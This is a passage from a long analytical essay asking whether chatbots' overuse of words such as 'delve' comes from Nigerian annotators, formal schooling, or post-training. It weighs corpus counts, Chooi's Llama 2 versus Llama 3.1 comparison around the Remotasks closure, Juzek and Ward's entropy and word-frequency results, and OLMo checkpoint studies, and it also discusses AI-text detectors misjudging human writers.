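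If the five Nigerian and 22 American occurrences were all independent, chance would produce a Nigerian count this high only about once in 70 tries. But double-counted bigrams violate that assumption, as does any author who repeats a favourite word. Even with independence, five occurrences are compatible with a true Nigerian rate anywhere from about 4 to 29 per million, and at the low end Nigerians would hardly differ from Americans.

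The two samples may also contain different kinds of writing, which Chooi names as a limitation of his whole comparison. In Juzek and Ward's counts, "delve", "delves" and "delved" together occur 3.6 times per million in news and transcripts and 1.5 times in biomedical abstracts, a more than twofold difference between kinds of writing that has nothing to do with Nigeria. Chooi also says that the word is too rare in his data for strong conclusions.

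The two studies disagree less than they seem to. Juzek and Ward compared varieties within one family of corpora, while Chooi compared a Nigerian corpus from that family with American text from elsewhere. Both results are consistent with a moderately higher rate of "delve" in Nigerian English.

A much larger corpus could settle the matter. GloWbE, the corpus of Global Web-based English, has about 1.9 billion words from 20 countries, including Nigeria. *CORPORA AND AI / LLMs*, a set of tests from the site that hosts GloWbE, puts it at about 100 times the size of the International Corpus of English. The tests also use a stricter standard, counting a word as characteristic of a country only if it occurs there at least 60 times, in at least 20 different texts. This excludes words that only one or two authors like. "Delve" falls far short of that standard in Chooi's Nigerian sample. The words that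 met it for Nigeria include "tribalistic", "wizkid" and "talkless".

Countries have unequal shares of GloWbE, but even one with a hundredth of it would have 19 million words. At Chooi's Nigerian rate, those would include more than 200 occurrences of "delve", enough to distinguish a real difference from the habits of a few writers. Neither Chooi nor Juzek and Ward made that count, and Hern cites none. It would need text from before ChatGPT's release, since a Nigerian web page from 2024, like a medical abstract, may contain "delve" because a chatbot helped write it.

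### From annotators' usage to the chatbot's

If the counts are right, Nigerians use "delve" four times as often as Americans. Whether this could explain ChatGPT's habit depends on how much more often ChatGPT uses the word than either group does.

| Text | "Delve", "delves" and "delved" per million |
|---|---|
| Biomedical abstracts (Juzek and Ward) | 1.5 |
| American writing (Chooi) | 3.1 |
| News and transcripts (Juzek and Ward) | 3.6 |
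| Nigerian writing (Chooi) | 12.5 |
| Abstracts by GPT-4o-mini (Juzek and Ward) | 41.8 |
| Abstracts by ChatGPT-3.5 (Juzek and Ward) | 209.3 |

ChatGPT-3.5 used "delve" about 17 times as often as the Nigerian writers in Chooi's sample. If Nigerians had written all of its example answers and the model had copied their vocabulary faithfully, it should have used the word about 12 times per million words. If a fifth of the annotators had been Nigerian and the rest American, the figure would be about 5. Genre doesn't explain the gap, since people use "delve" less in biomedical abstracts than in news. Even if the annotators wrote more formally at work than Nigerians do on average, they would have had to use the word at an extraordinary rate to account for the difference.

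Copying a dialect therefore can't by itself explain the size of the effect. Dialect could still explain why the habit settled on "delve", if Nigerian raters slightly favoured the word and training enlarged that preference. No corpus can show whether raters have such a preference, and Juzek and Ward investigated the question with an experiment on raters from the Global South.

Regional usage could also enter through pretraining text. *Why Does A.I. Write Like … That?* (ayjay, 2025) quotes an essay which argues that some regional usages become general because chatbots learn from more or less the entire internet. Chooi's rates also count against this explanation. If 1% of the pretraining text were Nigerian and the rest American, the overall frequency would be 3.2 per million instead of 3.1.

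If annotators' English did pass into chatbots, other features of it should have appeared along with "delve". *Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT* (2024), a study of how GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 respond to ten varieties of English, lists features of Nigerian English, including borrowed words such as "oga" (a master or boss) and grammatical patterns such as "I am smelling something burning", "You like that, isn't it?" and plurals like "furnitures" and "equipments". Chatbots don't normally write like this. The study found that both models default to "standard" English.

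That is evidence against a wholesale transfer of Nigerian English, but weaker evidence against Hern's claim. Annotators who know that a client wants standard English will keep "oga" and "furnitures" out of their answers, and raters can't select a form that the model never produces. Neither constraint would exclude "delve", which is standard English everywhere and supposedly differs between countries only in frequency. A fair test would look at features that are correct English in any country but more common in Nigeria.

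Chatbots' formality may come partly from Nigerian English. Chooi cites the linguist Farooq Kperogi, who reports that Nigerians use the phrase "colloquial English" to mean bad English. Chooi also cites other work that describes formal English in Nigeria as a sign of learning. Most Nigerians learn English at school instead of at home, which strengthens the association. Chatbots often avoid contractions such as "it's", which would be consistent with this preference for formality. But in a survey at one Nigerian college, 87% of students used contractions in their writing, although most of them thought that doing so affected their fluency.

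Vocabulary is another candidate, but the Nigerian replies to Graham support Hern's argument less than they first appear to. In TheCable's collection, one user remembers school principals saying "lackadaisical", "gallivant" and "perambulate". Wale Lawal, the editor of the Nigerian magazine The Republic, thought the most exciting thing about Nigerian English was its invented and repurposed words, such as "razz" and "one kind". None of these is among Juzek and Ward's 21 marker words. This is weak evidence, since a word like "gallivant" would rarely appear in scientific abstracts anyway. Still, anyone who attributes "delve" to dialect has to explain why the model picked it up but not so many other words that Nigerians recognise as their own. They also have to account for "showcasing", "underscores" and "intricate", which Hern's argument does not address.

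### Formal schooling as another explanation

Several African writers accept that their prose resembles a chatbot's but explain the resemblance without reference to annotators. In *I'm Kenyan. I Don't Write Like ChatGPT*, Olang (2025) traces it to school. A client had returned one of his proposals and asked for "a more human touch" because it sounded a little like ChatGPT. Olang agrees that he and the chatbot both use balanced sentences, linking phrases and dashes, and thinks the client was wrong only about where his habits came from.

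Olang learned them for the Kenya Certificate of Primary Education, an examination that decided which secondary school a child could attend. The composition paper lasted forty minutes and was marked out of 40. Teachers told pupils to open with a proverb, and the conclusion was supposed to return to it. They also told pupils to show a wide vocabulary, for example by writing "strode purposefully" instead of "walked". Pupils filled exercise books with impressive words and listened to the best essays of earlier years read aloud. Olang argues that this English descends from that of colonial administrators and missionaries, and that after independence it became a mark of education and a way into good jobs.

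He thinks chatbots reached a similar style separately, by training on two centuries of books, along with academic papers, encyclopaedias and legal documents. On this account, Kenyan pupils and language models write in similar ways because they learned from the same kind of text, so the similarity could have arisen without Kenyan annotators.

The Nigerian writer Kọ́lá Túbọ̀sún suspects that *Reader's Digest* is one reason Nigerians say "delve" where others say "dive", and "exorbitant", "interim" and "panacea" where others say "expensive", "temporary" and "solution". In *Delving Into Reader's Digest*, he recalls the old copies of the American magazine in his father's study in Ìbàdàn, with their regular puzzle column, "It Pays to Increase Your Word Power". Many of his friends' parents subscribed as well. Readers met these words in print, and using them in conversation suggested learning, even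 if it sounded slightly awkward. Túbọ̀sún calls all this conjecture. He too points out that language models train on magazines, novels and journals, where nobody expects colloquial language.

Their account belongs with the imitation explanation, and it fits the tone of chatbots better than Hern's does. It doesn't depend on a workforce that hasn't been documented. It can also explain why people from many countries recognise their own style in chatbot text, since schools taught a formal written English across much of the former British Empire. In BusinessDay's report, Stephanie Busari, a senior editor at CNN, said that people who learn English as a second language tend to speak it more formally.

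A shared education in formal English has the same problem as dialect as an explanation for the marker words. Even scientific abstracts from before ChatGPT, which are very formal, use these words too rarely to explain how often chatbots use them. Olang's examples are mostly ways of structuring prose, such as grouping points in threes or writing "not only X, but also Y", along with connectives such as "furthermore" and "moreover". A shared education in formal English could explain these habits but not "delves".

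The schooling account also predicts that a base model prompted for an essay would show much of the formal style before any training on annotators' work.

### When readers mistake a person for a chatbot

The likeness harms people, whatever its origin. Ankita Gupta, the chief executive of a technology company, said in the discussion of Graham's post that she was rejecting all content containing words such as "delve", "robust" and "safeguard". BusinessDay collected accounts from affected Nigerians. Farida Adamu said she had watered down the writing in her thesis so that a detector would stop flagging it. The journalist Ruona Meyer said that her brother, a postgraduate, was suspected by his university of using ChatGPT for assignments. He had to write a paragraph in class on a question from the lecturer, and the detector still labelled it as probably ChatGPT's. These are personal reports on social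 media, but if Meyer's is accurate, it is hard to dismiss, because her brother wrote the text on the spot.

Rejecting a text for one word is a poor method, and it is poorest for writers who use the word most. The odds that a chatbot wrote a text containing "delve" can be estimated roughly as:

odds afterwards = odds beforehand × (chatbot's rate ÷ person's rate)

Suppose that a chatbot writes one email in ten. With ChatGPT-3.5's rate and Chooi's American rate, a single "delve" raises the probability that a chatbot wrote the email from 10% to about 88%. With the Nigerian rate, the probability rises to only 65%, so an investor who deletes the email will be wrong about one time in three. GPT-4o-mini uses the word less, and at its rate the probabilities are about 60% for an American correspondent and 27% for a Nigerian one. These figures are only illustrations, because they share the weakness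 of Chooi's counts and assume that chatbots use "delve" as often in emails as in abstracts. But "delve" is weaker evidence against people who use it more, and it becomes less useful as evidence as chatbots change.

Automatic detectors mostly rely on broader measures than single words. Olang describes perplexity, which measures how hard a text is for a language model to predict, and "burstiness", which measures how much its sentences vary in length and structure. Detectors treat low values of both as signs of machine writing. Olang remembers Kenyan schools rewarding the regular, predictable prose that scores low on these measures. Chooi cites a 2023 study in which Liang and colleagues found that detectors are biased against non-native English speakers.

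Chooi suggests that annotators may contribute to this bias. If training moves a chatbot's English towards that of the countries where its annotators live, then detectors that compare a text with chatbot output will flag people from those countries more often. He raises this as a concern but has not tested it. Perplexity is a simpler explanation, since someone who writes carefully in a second language may choose common, predictable phrasing whether or not any chatbot learned from their compatriots. Chooi proposes running detectors on corpora of different Englishes to see whether the errors cluster in annotators' countries. The most informative comparison would be with countries where people also learn English formally at school but few work as annotators. If detectors made just as many mistakes there, annotators would be an unlikely cause.

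In May 2026 the Trinidadian writer Jamir Nazir won the Caribbean regional award of the Commonwealth Short Story Prize for "The Serpent in the Grove", and a large dispute followed over whether he had written it. Global Voices' *The serpent in the code* (2026) discusses what such allegations mean for writers in the region. The authorship is contested, so the case can't be counted as a known false accusation.

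Readers now look for signs other than "delve". The Decoder's *Y Combinator founder Paul Graham says AI-written founder emails feel like being lied to* reports that Graham now associates chatbots with a "hard-hitting journalistic style", and that he has never finished reading an email sent under a person's name but clearly written by AI.

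## A comparison of Llama models from before and after Nigerian annotators lost access

Counts of Nigerian and American writing cannot show whether annotators' English passes into a chatbot. A direct test would train the same model twice, once with Nigerian annotators and once with American ones. Chooi approximated this by comparing two existing models, Llama 2, which Meta released in July 2023, and Llama 3.1, which it released in July 2024. In March 2024, the annotation platform Remotasks closed to workers in Nigeria. If Nigerians helped train only Llama 2, and a model picks up its annotators' English, then post-training should have moved Llama 2, but not Llama 3.1, towards Nigerian English. This is a natural experiment because it relies on an event the researcher did not arrange. Chooi left out Llama 3, which Meta released in April 2024, because Nigerians could have worked on it before the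 closure.

### The closing of Remotasks

*Scale and Remotasks* (Scale AI, 2023) describes employees and contractors around the world who support RLHF and model training. *Remotasks users unable to access popular online gig site* (Musau, 2024) lists copywriting among the tasks on Remotasks, so some workers wrote text as well as judging it.

Kenyan workers learned of the closure from an email announcing the end of operations in their location from 8 March 2024 and taking them off their current projects. The email gave no specific reason, according to *Popular online gig site Remotasks ceases Kenyan operations* (Wanga, 2024). A Scale spokesperson later cited "enhanced security protocols", according to Gold's Computerworld summary of Rest of World's investigation. Scale also blocked new sign-ups in several other countries, including India and Vietnam.

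The closure suits a natural experiment because it was abrupt and apparently had nothing to do with writing style. But Kenyans and Pakistanis lost access along with Nigerians, so an effect on the models wouldn't show whose English had caused it. Some workers may also have regained access. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a WhatsApp group, run by someone with a Kenyan phone number, that offered verified Outlier accounts based in the United States, Canada and the Philippines. Outlier is a sister company of Remotasks.

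A bigger problem is that Chooi has no record of Nigerians working on Llama 2 and infers that they did from Meta's probable use of Scale AI. Meta's paper, *Llama 2* (2023), mentions annotation platforms and vendors without naming them. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of what developers disclose about training, found nothing on the annotators' number or demographics in that paper or Meta's later ones. It reports that Meta tested candidates' grammar and writing style, at least for those who would write example answers. Such tests could favour careful, formal writers wherever they live.

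### Measuring the distance between two bodies of text

Chooi gave the base and chat versions of each model the same prompts, taken from two standard sets of chatbot test questions. (Meta calls the chat version of Llama 3.1 "Instruct".) Each version's answers contained about 224,000 to 257,000 bigrams. He compared the frequencies of these bigrams with their frequencies in the Nigerian and American corpora he had used to count "delve".

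His measure, Jensen-Shannon distance, starts from the share of a corpus that each bigram takes up. Let *P* and *Q* be the lists of shares for two corpora, and *M* the average of the two lists. The entropy *H* of a list measures how unpredictable a randomly drawn bigram is:

*H*(*P*) = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

distance(*P*, *Q*) = √[*H*(*M*) − ½*H*(*P*) − ½*H*(*Q*)]

The distance is 0 for identical lists and 1 for lists with no bigram in common. Suppose two corpora contain only "it is" and "it's a", in proportions of 80 to 20 in one and 40 to 60 in the other. The average is 60 to 40. The entropies are 0.722 and 0.971 for the two corpora and 0.971 for the average. The distance is therefore √(0.971 − 0.361 − 0.485), or about 0.35.

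Gerlach, Font-Clos and Altmann (2015) point out in *Similarity of symbol frequency distributions with heavy tails* that the quantity under the square root is the average amount of information that one randomly drawn item gives about which of the two texts it came from. Llama 2's base model is at a distance of 0.69 from the Nigerian corpus, so a single bigram gives about 0.48 bits on average, where one full bit would identify the source with certainty.

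A distance of this size is weak evidence about dialect, because a chatbot's answers also differ from a corpus in topic and layout. Chooi therefore takes each model's distance from the American corpus and subtracts its distance from the Nigerian one. The larger this gap, the closer the model is to Nigerian English relative to American English. He then measures how much post-training changed the gap in each family of models.

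This method, called difference-in-differences, removes any influence that stays constant, such as a head start from pretraining. But it can identify the effect of losing the annotators only if post-training would otherwise have changed the gap by the same amount in both families.

### What happened to the distances

| Model | Distance from American corpus | Distance from Nigerian corpus | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
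| Llama 2, base | 0.7062 | 0.6913 | 0.0149 |
| Llama 2 Chat | 0.7128 | 0.6946 | 0.0182 |
| Llama 3.1, base | 0.7064 | 0.6915 | 0.0149 |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct | 0.7224 | 0.7091 | 0.0133 |

The two base models have the same gap, which Chooi takes as a sign that pretraining did not cause the later difference. Post-training widened the gap by 0.0033 in Llama 2 and narrowed it by 0.0016 in Llama 3.1. The two changes differ by 0.0049, in the direction that the dialect explanation predicts.

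Llama 2's distance from the Nigerian corpus grew by 0.0033, and its distance from the American corpus grew twice as much, by 0.0066. Chooi describes this as a move towards Nigerian English, but Llama 2 Chat is closer to Nigerian English only in relation to American English. Llama 3.1 moved much further from both corpora, by 0.0176 from the Nigerian one and 0.0160 from the American one.

The two chat models' answers are also closer to each other (0.6011) than to their own base models' answers (0.6486 for Llama 2 and 0.6691 for Llama 3.1). Much of the change from post-training therefore seems common to both families. Part of that change is that chat models carry out the request. When Chooi asked for a travel blog post about Hawaii, Llama 2's base model described what such a post should contain, while the chat version wrote one.

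Chooi gives no margin of error for any of these distances, so it is hard to know whether 0.0049 is more than noise. Gerlach and colleagues showed that even two samples from the same source will appear to differ on average. This error shrinks slowly as the samples grow, because many words are rare and pairs of words are rarer still. Llama 2 Chat produced 13% fewer bigrams than its base model, which alone would tend to make it look further from both corpora.

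Subtracting one distance from the other should cancel some of this error, but probably not all of it, because the American corpus is 17 times the size of the Nigerian one. *Quantifying the Dissimilarity of Texts* (2023) analyses the error for samples of unequal size. Generating the answers several times and resampling the texts in both corpora would show more directly how much the gap varies by chance.

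### Contractions and formality

To find the phrases behind the result, Chooi scored each bigram by multiplying two numbers. One is how much more common the bigram is in the Nigerian corpus than in the American one. The other is how much more post-training raised its frequency in Llama 2 than in Llama 3.1. The score is high for bigrams that are typical of Nigerian writing and gained more in Llama 2. It is also high for bigrams that are typical of American writing and gained more in Llama 3.1, because both numbers are then negative and their product is positive.

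The ten highest-scoring bigrams on the Nigerian side include "it is" and "is not", while those on the American side include "it's a" and "it's not". Chooi connects this with the prestige of formal English in Nigeria and suggests that Nigerian annotators preferred answers without contractions.

He considers two objections. One is that young Nigerians, who may do most of the annotation, do use contractions, as the survey at a Nigerian college found. He replies that the students' doubts about their fluency, and the fact that the survey exists, imply a continuing stigma. This is weak evidence about annotators, since researchers may survey a habit for many reasons.

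The other objection is that post-training might make any chatbot more formal, whoever the annotators are. Chooi replies that both families should then have moved away from contractions, whereas Llama 3.1 moved towards them. But his scores don't establish that Llama 3.1 did. Suppose post-training cut "it's a" from 300 to 100 occurrences per million in Llama 2, and from 300 to 250 in Llama 3.1. Both models would have become more formal, but the phrase would still appear on the American side because its frequency fell further in Llama 2. Chooi does not report the frequencies of contractions in all four sets of answers, which would show whether Llama 3.1 used them more after post-training.

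Differences in genre could also explain the lists. The Nigerian list includes "such as", "can be" and "should be", which are common in explanatory prose. The American list includes "i was", "and then" and "do you", which suit stories and conversation. Chooi removed speech and television transcripts from the American sample, but the source corpus also contains fiction and blogs. He acknowledges that genre might explain his result better than style does.

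Both base models are closer to the Nigerian corpus, although Chooi describes internet text as predominantly American English. That initial gap is more than four times as large as the change in Llama 2, and corpus size doesn't explain it, since a smaller sample should normally look further away. The measure therefore seems to pick up something other than nationality, which is another reason to suspect genre.

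A constant difference in genre would cancel out of the calculation, but a change in the models' genre would not. If Meta trained Llama 2 to explain things formally and Llama 3.1 to chat, Llama 2 would drift towards the more formal corpus and Llama 3.1 away from it, regardless of where the annotators lived. None of the 20 listed bigrams contains a marker word, so even a real effect would explain a chatbot's formality better than its vocabulary.

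### "Delve" before and after the closure

If Nigerian annotators caused the overuse of "delve", the word should have become less common after they lost access. Chooi counted bigrams containing "delve" in all four sets of answers.

| Model | Bigrams with "delve" | All bigrams | Per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, base | 1 | 256,597 | 3.9 |
| Llama 2 Chat | 7 | 223,695 | 31.3 |
| Llama 3.1, base | 2 | 243,634 | 8.2 |
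| Llama 3.1 Instruct | 12 | 243,718 | 49.2 |

The later chat model used "delve" more than the earlier one, contrary to what the dialect explanation predicts. That explanation does slightly better if one compares each chat model with its own base model, because the rate rose eightfold in Llama 2 and sixfold in Llama 3.1. But the eightfold figure depends on a single bigram in the base model's answers, and a second would have cut it to fourfold. The difference between 7 and 12 occurrences could also easily be chance. Chooi notes that the larger relative increase in Llama 2 makes it tempting to blame Nigerian annotators, but declines to draw a conclusion from so few occurrences.

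The word becomes more common after post-training in both families, but the counts are very small. If the pattern is real, the increase in Llama 3.1 apparently did not depend on Nigerian annotators on Remotasks.

### What else changed between Llama 2 and Llama 3.1

Meta changed its training method considerably between the two releases. For Llama 2, it collected 27,540 example answers through vendors and more than a million human comparisons, then used reinforcement learning. Its researchers noticed that using different annotation platforms and vendors could lead to markedly different performance. This supports Chooi's general idea that the choice of annotators matters, although the researchers were describing the model's quality, not its dialect.

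According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta used models to generate most of the training data for the later models, and used DPO to train them. The chat model typically wrote 10 to 30 answers to a prompt, and a reward model picked the best one as an example to imitate. In later rounds, Meta added instructions that steered the tone and style of these answers. It also filtered out data with too many emojis or exclamation marks and limited the share of examples containing phrases such as "I'm sorry". Any of these steps could have changed how often the model used contractions.

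Human judgments still mattered because Meta trained the reward model on them, using all the preference data collected so far in each of six rounds. If Nigerians supplied some of those judgments before March 2024, their preferences could still have influenced Llama 3.1 after they lost access. In that case, Chooi's comparison would understate their effect.

Llama 3, which Chooi skipped, could help to separate the effect of losing the annotators from the effect of changing the training recipe. Meta released it six weeks after the closure, so most of the annotation was presumably done before the annotators lost access. Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two chatbots' answers, compared the largest Llama 3 model then available with five leading models and found it friendlier and more conversational. If a model that Nigerians may have helped to train already had the informal tone,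 their departure is unlikely to have caused it. However, Arena did not compare Llama 3 with Llama 2, so this evidence is only suggestive. Running Chooi's measurements on Llama 3 would be a better test.

The models also differ in size. Chooi used the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. He suggests repeating the study with the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, which would be a closer match.

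### Checks with Kenyan and Philippine English

Chooi proposes repeating the comparison with other varieties of English. Remotasks closed in Kenya but not in the Philippines, and both countries have annotators and a published corpus. If losing the annotators caused the change, Llama 3.1 should have moved away from Kenyan English, relative to American English, as it did from Nigerian English, but not from Philippine English. A similar change for all three varieties would suggest that the recipe or the corpora caused it.

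This test would depend on where Meta's annotators actually were. AP's *Former Meta contractor Sama to lay off more than 1,000 workers* (2026) reports that Sama continued to label AI data for Meta after ending its content moderation work for the company. Kenyans may therefore have kept contributing after Remotasks closed, although AP does not say whether any of that work was for Llama. Because accounts were traded, some work recorded as Philippine could also have come from Kenya.

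Chooi also suggests adding New Zealand English, since few New Zealanders are likely to have worked as annotators. The New Zealand corpus belongs to the same family as the Nigerian, Kenyan and Philippine ones, so using it in place of the American sample would greatly reduce the difference in genre.

In the cleanest experiment he proposes, developers would take identical base models, give them the same supervised fine-tuning, and then use annotators from a different English-speaking population for each. The models would differ only in their annotators, and nobody would have to guess from a platform's closure who had worked on them.

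## Comparisons of models before and after each stage of training

Chooi compared Llama models from before and after a platform's closure. Comparing one model before and after its own post-training takes less guesswork, because both versions have the same architecture, tokeniser (the algorithm that cuts text into tokens) and pretraining. None of these can fully explain why only the later version overuses a word. Juzek and Ward found no version of ChatGPT that outsiders could measure in this way, so they also used Llama.

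### How certain a model is about the next word

Juzek and Ward began with the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. They gave its base and chat versions the 10,000 human abstracts they had sampled, then the versions that ChatGPT-3.5 had written. For each set they calculated per-word entropy, which measures how widely a model spreads probability over the possible next words:

entropy per word = −(1/*L*) Σ *p* log *p*

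Here *p* is the probability of a possible next word and *L* is the length of the text. Suppose a text begins "This study", and a base model gives "examines", "investigates", "reports" and "delves" a probability of 25% each. The entropy at that point is 2 bits. If the chat version gives "delves" 85% and the other three 5% each, the entropy falls to about 0.85 bits.

| Model | Human abstracts, base → chat | ChatGPT's abstracts, base → chat | Extra fall on ChatGPT's abstracts |
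|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (7B) | 1.616 → 1.051 | 1.633 → 0.886 | 0.182 |
| Llama 3 (8B) | 1.862 → 1.174 | 1.928 → 1.165 | 0.075 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 1.854 → 1.731 | 1.838 → 1.653 | 0.062 |

Post-training lowered the entropy on both kinds of text. Much of this fall is unrelated to the words ChatGPT overuses, because post-training makes models' predictions more certain in general. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (Yang, 2026) describes how post-training concentrates probability on fewer continuations, especially early in an answer.

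The extra fall on ChatGPT's abstracts is more informative. Llama 2's entropy fell by 0.747 on these and by 0.565 on the human abstracts, so the chat version's predictions had become especially certain on ChatGPT's prose. The difference between the two falls is less than half as large in Llama 3 and slightly smaller again in Llama 3.1. The predictions of Llama 3's chat version are almost equally certain on the two kinds of text. Juzek and Ward give no margin of error, so it is hard to know how reliable the smaller differences are.

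They conclude that architecture and most algorithms are probably not the main causes of overuse, since the two versions share them, and that fine-tuning and RLHF may be important. They also caution that some other feature of ChatGPT's text could explain the difference, rather than the marker words.

That caution is well founded, because entropy doesn't measure which word a model predicts. In the invented example, it would fall just as far if the chat version gave the 85% to "examines". The marker words are also much too rare to account for the result. In ChatGPT's abstracts, all 21 together occur about 1,100 times per million words, or once in 900 words. To produce an average extra fall of 0.182, entropy would have to fall by about 165 at each marker word. Llama 2 chooses among 32,000 tokens, so its entropy at any point can't exceed 15 bits. Nearly all the difference must therefore come from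 the rest of the text. The test suggests that Llama 2's style became more like ChatGPT's after post-training, but it doesn't show that Llama 2 learned to use "delve".

### Words that became more common in Llama 3.2

In a later comparison, Juzek and Ward cut 9,853 PubMed abstracts from 2020 in half and asked the base and Instruct versions of Llama 3.2, with 3 billion parameters, to continue from the first half. They used GPT-4o to remove repeated sentences and remarks such as "Certainly, here is ..." from the continuations, which left about 2.3 million words from Base and 2.2 million from Instruct. They then counted the words each version wrote, grouping forms of the same word, such as "delve" and "delves", and separating nouns from verbs.

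| Word | Per million, Base | Per million, Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| nuanced (adjective) | 0.6 | 51.4 |
| firstly | 2.4 | 119.2 |
| secondly | 6.1 | 103.4 |
| reliance | 1.2 | 40.1 |
| generalizability | 2.4 | 78.5 |
| underscore (verb) | 4.3 | 124.9 |
| necessitate | 0.6 | 9.6 |
| radar | 0.6 | 16.4 |

Instruct used 814 words significantly more often than Base did. Juzek and Ward then compared Instruct's output with the real second halves of the abstracts, and found that it also used 813 of the 814 words significantly more often than the human authors had. For these words, post-training moved Llama away from human usage. The list includes 28 of the 32 marker words that Juzek and Ward had collected from earlier research, most of it on ChatGPT and on published papers. Chatbots from two companies therefore seem to overuse many of the same words.

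Llama 3.2 probably did not simply copy its overuse of the verb "underscore" from its pretraining text, because the base version did not overuse it. In Juzek and Ward's earlier counts, "underscore", "underscores" and "underscoring" together occurred 14.6 times per million words in PubMed abstracts from 2020. The base version used the verb only 4.3 times per million, less than a third as often as people did, while the Instruct version used it more than eight times as often as people.

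A rate of 0.6 per million in a body of text this size amounts to one or two occurrences, so the percentage increases are very unstable. "Nuanced" rose by 8,342%, but the figure would have been about half that if Base had used the word twice as often. Instruct used it about a hundred times, so the increase itself isn't in doubt. Some other entries on the list are artefacts. "Radar" is there because several of the sampled abstracts were about radar and Instruct kept to that subject in its continuations. "Theanine", a compound found in tea, probably made the list in the same way.

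The software that labelled parts of speech also made mistakes. It recorded a verb "multifacete", evidently from "multifaceted", and a verb "nuance" that rose from 0.6 to 39 per million. If most instances of the verb "nuance" are really the adjective "nuanced", Instruct's true rate for the adjective is around 90 per million.

A bigger problem is that Instruct differs from Base in several ways at once. Its post-training included supervised fine-tuning, DPO, and work on tool use and safety. Juzek and Ward consider learning from human feedback the most plausible cause of the overuse because none of the other differences is known to produce it, but that may only mean that few people had checked. Meta used models to write most of the post-training data for the Llama 3 generation, so Llama could have learned "nuanced" by imitating another model's answers before preference tuning began. Juzek and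 Ward later tested raters' preferences directly, with texts chosen using this word list. Finding the stage responsible, however, requires a copy of the model saved between supervised fine-tuning and preference tuning.

### The arrival of "serendipity" in OLMo

The Allen Institute for AI releases copies of its OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 models, called checkpoints, saved after supervised fine-tuning, after DPO, and after the final reinforcement learning. Juzek and Ward name OLMo as a strong option for repeating their comparison. Nobody seems to have published a count of words such as "delve" at each of these stages.

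The closest study, *The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026), gave 105 language models 96 prompts such as "Name a tree. Reply with one word only." When the prompt was to pick a word, 46% of the answers were "serendipity". Of the 122 different answers to that prompt, "serendipity" ranked 113th by frequency in ordinary text. As with marker words such as "delve", the models used it much more often than its frequency in human writing would predict.

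Parikh then made the same request about 200 times at each training stage of OLMo 3.1, a 32-billion-parameter model. The base version never answered "serendipity". After supervised fine-tuning, it was the most common answer, at 14%. Its share fell to 7% after DPO and 2% after reinforcement learning, so preference tuning made the word less common, at least in this model. Two smaller models, OLMo 3 7B and Tülu 3 8B, never gave the word at any stage, although Parikh asked them only 50 times per stage.

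Because the training data are public, Parikh could search them for "serendipity". It appears in 395 of the 2.15 million examples used for supervised fine-tuning, or about one in 5,400. Some of those examples teach the model to use software tools, and one invented tool returns random words, most often "serendipity" (21 times). Parikh cautions that this is only a correlation, but it suggests that a model could learn to overuse a word by imitating machine-made examples, without any rater preferring it.

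As a broader measure, Parikh scored how unusual each checkpoint's answers were compared with those of the 105 models. The score is in bits, and a score one bit lower means the answers are, on average, twice as common among the other models.

| Model | Base | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 5.88 | 2.44 | 2.18 | 2.15 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 5.82 | 3.74 | 3.36 | 3.26 |
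| Tülu 3 8B | 8.69 | 5.62 | 5.75 | 5.92 |

Supervised fine-tuning brought all three models much closer to other chatbots. It made the largest model's answers about eleven times as common among the other models' answers, and DPO multiplied that by only 1.2. DPO moved Tülu 3 slightly further away from the other chatbots.

These figures overstate the effect of supervised fine-tuning, because a base model may not answer the question at all. Parikh therefore also compared the probabilities each model assigned to a short list of popular answers. The base models already ranked the most popular answer first in 56% to 68% of categories, compared with 17% expected by chance. In OLMo 3.1, fine-tuning left that share unchanged at 68% but raised the average probability of the top answer from 0.44 to 0.58. The base models' preference for popular answers may come from human writing, or from chatbot text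 already on the web when the developers collected their data.

A model that picks "serendipity" when asked for one word won't necessarily use it in an essay, and Parikh acknowledges that the census doesn't measure style. But the census does show that large differences can arise after pretraining. Two versions of the DeepSeek chatbot, v3-0324 and v3.2, descend from the same base model, yet their most common answers differ in 40 of the 96 categories.

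### Phrasing and variety at each stage

*Not X, but When* (Peng, Jing and colleagues, 2026) studied the Mandarin construction *bushi X, ershi Y* ("not X, but Y"). Five commercial models used it 2.5 to 9.2 times as densely as people did. In models with public checkpoints, both supervised fine-tuning and preference tuning tended to make it more common. This is closer than the census to a stage-by-stage count of a marker word because it measures a habit in full answers, though a construction may behave differently from a single word.

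Peng and colleagues classified 307 of these uses, with Claude, an AI model, labelling each one before an audit. Only four were defective, for example because they rejected something true. Another 52.8% were correct but unnecessary, compared with a third of the 33 human uses they classified. A developer who screens example answers for errors would therefore miss most of the unnecessary uses.

The Mandarin habit also matters for the dialect explanation, because English speakers complain about the same construction in chatbots' English. Nigerian English could hardly supply a Mandarin phrase directly. A model trained in both languages might carry a habit from one to the other, but the habit could just as easily have started with Chinese annotators and spread to English as the other way around.

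Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, compared OLMo 3 with Tülu 3 at matching stages of training to find out whether post-training makes different models write alike. Their 25 measures included the overlap in wording between two answers, the range of vocabulary, the use of headings and lists, and formulaic openings and closings.

Many of the differences between the two models became pronounced during supervised fine-tuning, especially in headings and in opening and closing formulas. Preference tuning then made the models' answers more similar in wording and content, but their headings, openings and closings differed even more by the end of training. Measured with embeddings, which represent the meaning of a text as a list of numbers, the distance between the two models' answers was 0.252 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.172 after DPO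 and 0.164 after reinforcement learning. Qiu and colleagues use the base models only as a rough reference because those models needed worked examples in the prompt to answer. The results are therefore more reliable on what DPO changed than on how much fine-tuning had changed before it.

The overlap in wording may have grown because preference tuning taught both models the same marker words. It could also have grown because their answers came to cover the same points, since two answers about bees that both mention pollination will share the word "pollination". Counting marker words separately from topic words would help distinguish these explanations.

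A model's answers can also become more alike in content while their vocabulary stays varied. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, generated 16 answers to each prompt from different versions of OLMo 3 7B and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. Through all three stages, they followed the Think version, which reasons at length before answering, and the Instruct version, which answers directly.

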